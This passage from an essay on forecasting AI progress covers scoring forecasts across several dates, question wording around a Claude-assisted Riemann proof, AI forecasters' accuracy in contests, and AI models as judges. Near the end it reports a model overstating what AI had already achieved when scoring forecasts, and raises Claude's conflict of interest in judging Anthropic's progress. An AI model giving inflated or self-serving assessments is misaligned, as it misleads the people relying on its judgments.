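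A yes-or-no score for 2025 alone would hide this difference. Suppose one person gave a 60% chance for 2025 and again for 2026, another gave 5% both times, and the event happened in 2026 but not in 2025. After the first year, the second person has a much better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.36. After both years, the first person has the better average, 0.26 against 0.45, and the likelihood ratio in that person's favor is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.05), or about five to one. People who disagree about timing should therefore ask the same question for several dates.

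The wording of a forecast also matters. Even with a deadline a year later, the Riemann proof would not have fulfilled McLau's forecast, because Claude is not an OpenAI model. A question requiring AI to work alone would probably resolve "no", because Alpöge chose the approach, although Claude later went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A question about the prize would remain open. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Clay Institute's president as saying that it drew up the rules "in a pre-AI era". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute also requires publication and a wait of at least two years, so it could not award the prize before late 2028.

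Forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress may be weaker evidence than they seem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts consider them one large correlated error, since AI's abilities tend to rise together, and expect forecasters to do better later. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Two people could test these explanations by comparing their forecasts with a simple trend extrapolation. If the extrapolation is repeatedly more accurate than both of their forecasts, they should give it more weight when forecasting AGI.

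### Can AI forecasters act as judges or write the questions?

An AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with added software that guides it through the research. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. It cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A second AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

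On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest that summer, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant, and was down from 20 points a year earlier.

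Claims that AI systems match human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench, are less certain. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. On questions taken from prediction markets, the test also gives forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat that price. Forecasters answering a private question about AGI would have no market price to start from.

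AI forecasters are also weakest on the questions that matter most to this dispute. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts think it still trails the best people on conditional questions. Yet the likelihood ratios in step 3 come from conditional forecasts. Telling an AI to assume that short timelines are right doesn't help either, because the AI then just raises its estimates for every question about AI.

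AI systems can help judge forecasts by finding evidence, but they shouldn't have the final word. Cotra used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol to help score her forecasts for 2026. Fable rated it likely that AI had already organized a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable also initially counted making a four-minute video with a coherent plot as something AI had already done. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the two systems found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

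Claude would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether Anthropic's AI has sped up research. Two people could name one model from each of two companies, ask both for a verdict with evidence, and accept the verdict if the models agree. Otherwise, a human referee would decide.

AI is better suited to drafting questions. It can produce a hundred in an afternoon, and the two sides can then keep those that would change their odds most and that depend on different causes. It can also look for borderline cases. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. An AI asked to invent ten events that almost met the criteria might have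 included this one, and the institute could have decided beforehand whether to count it.
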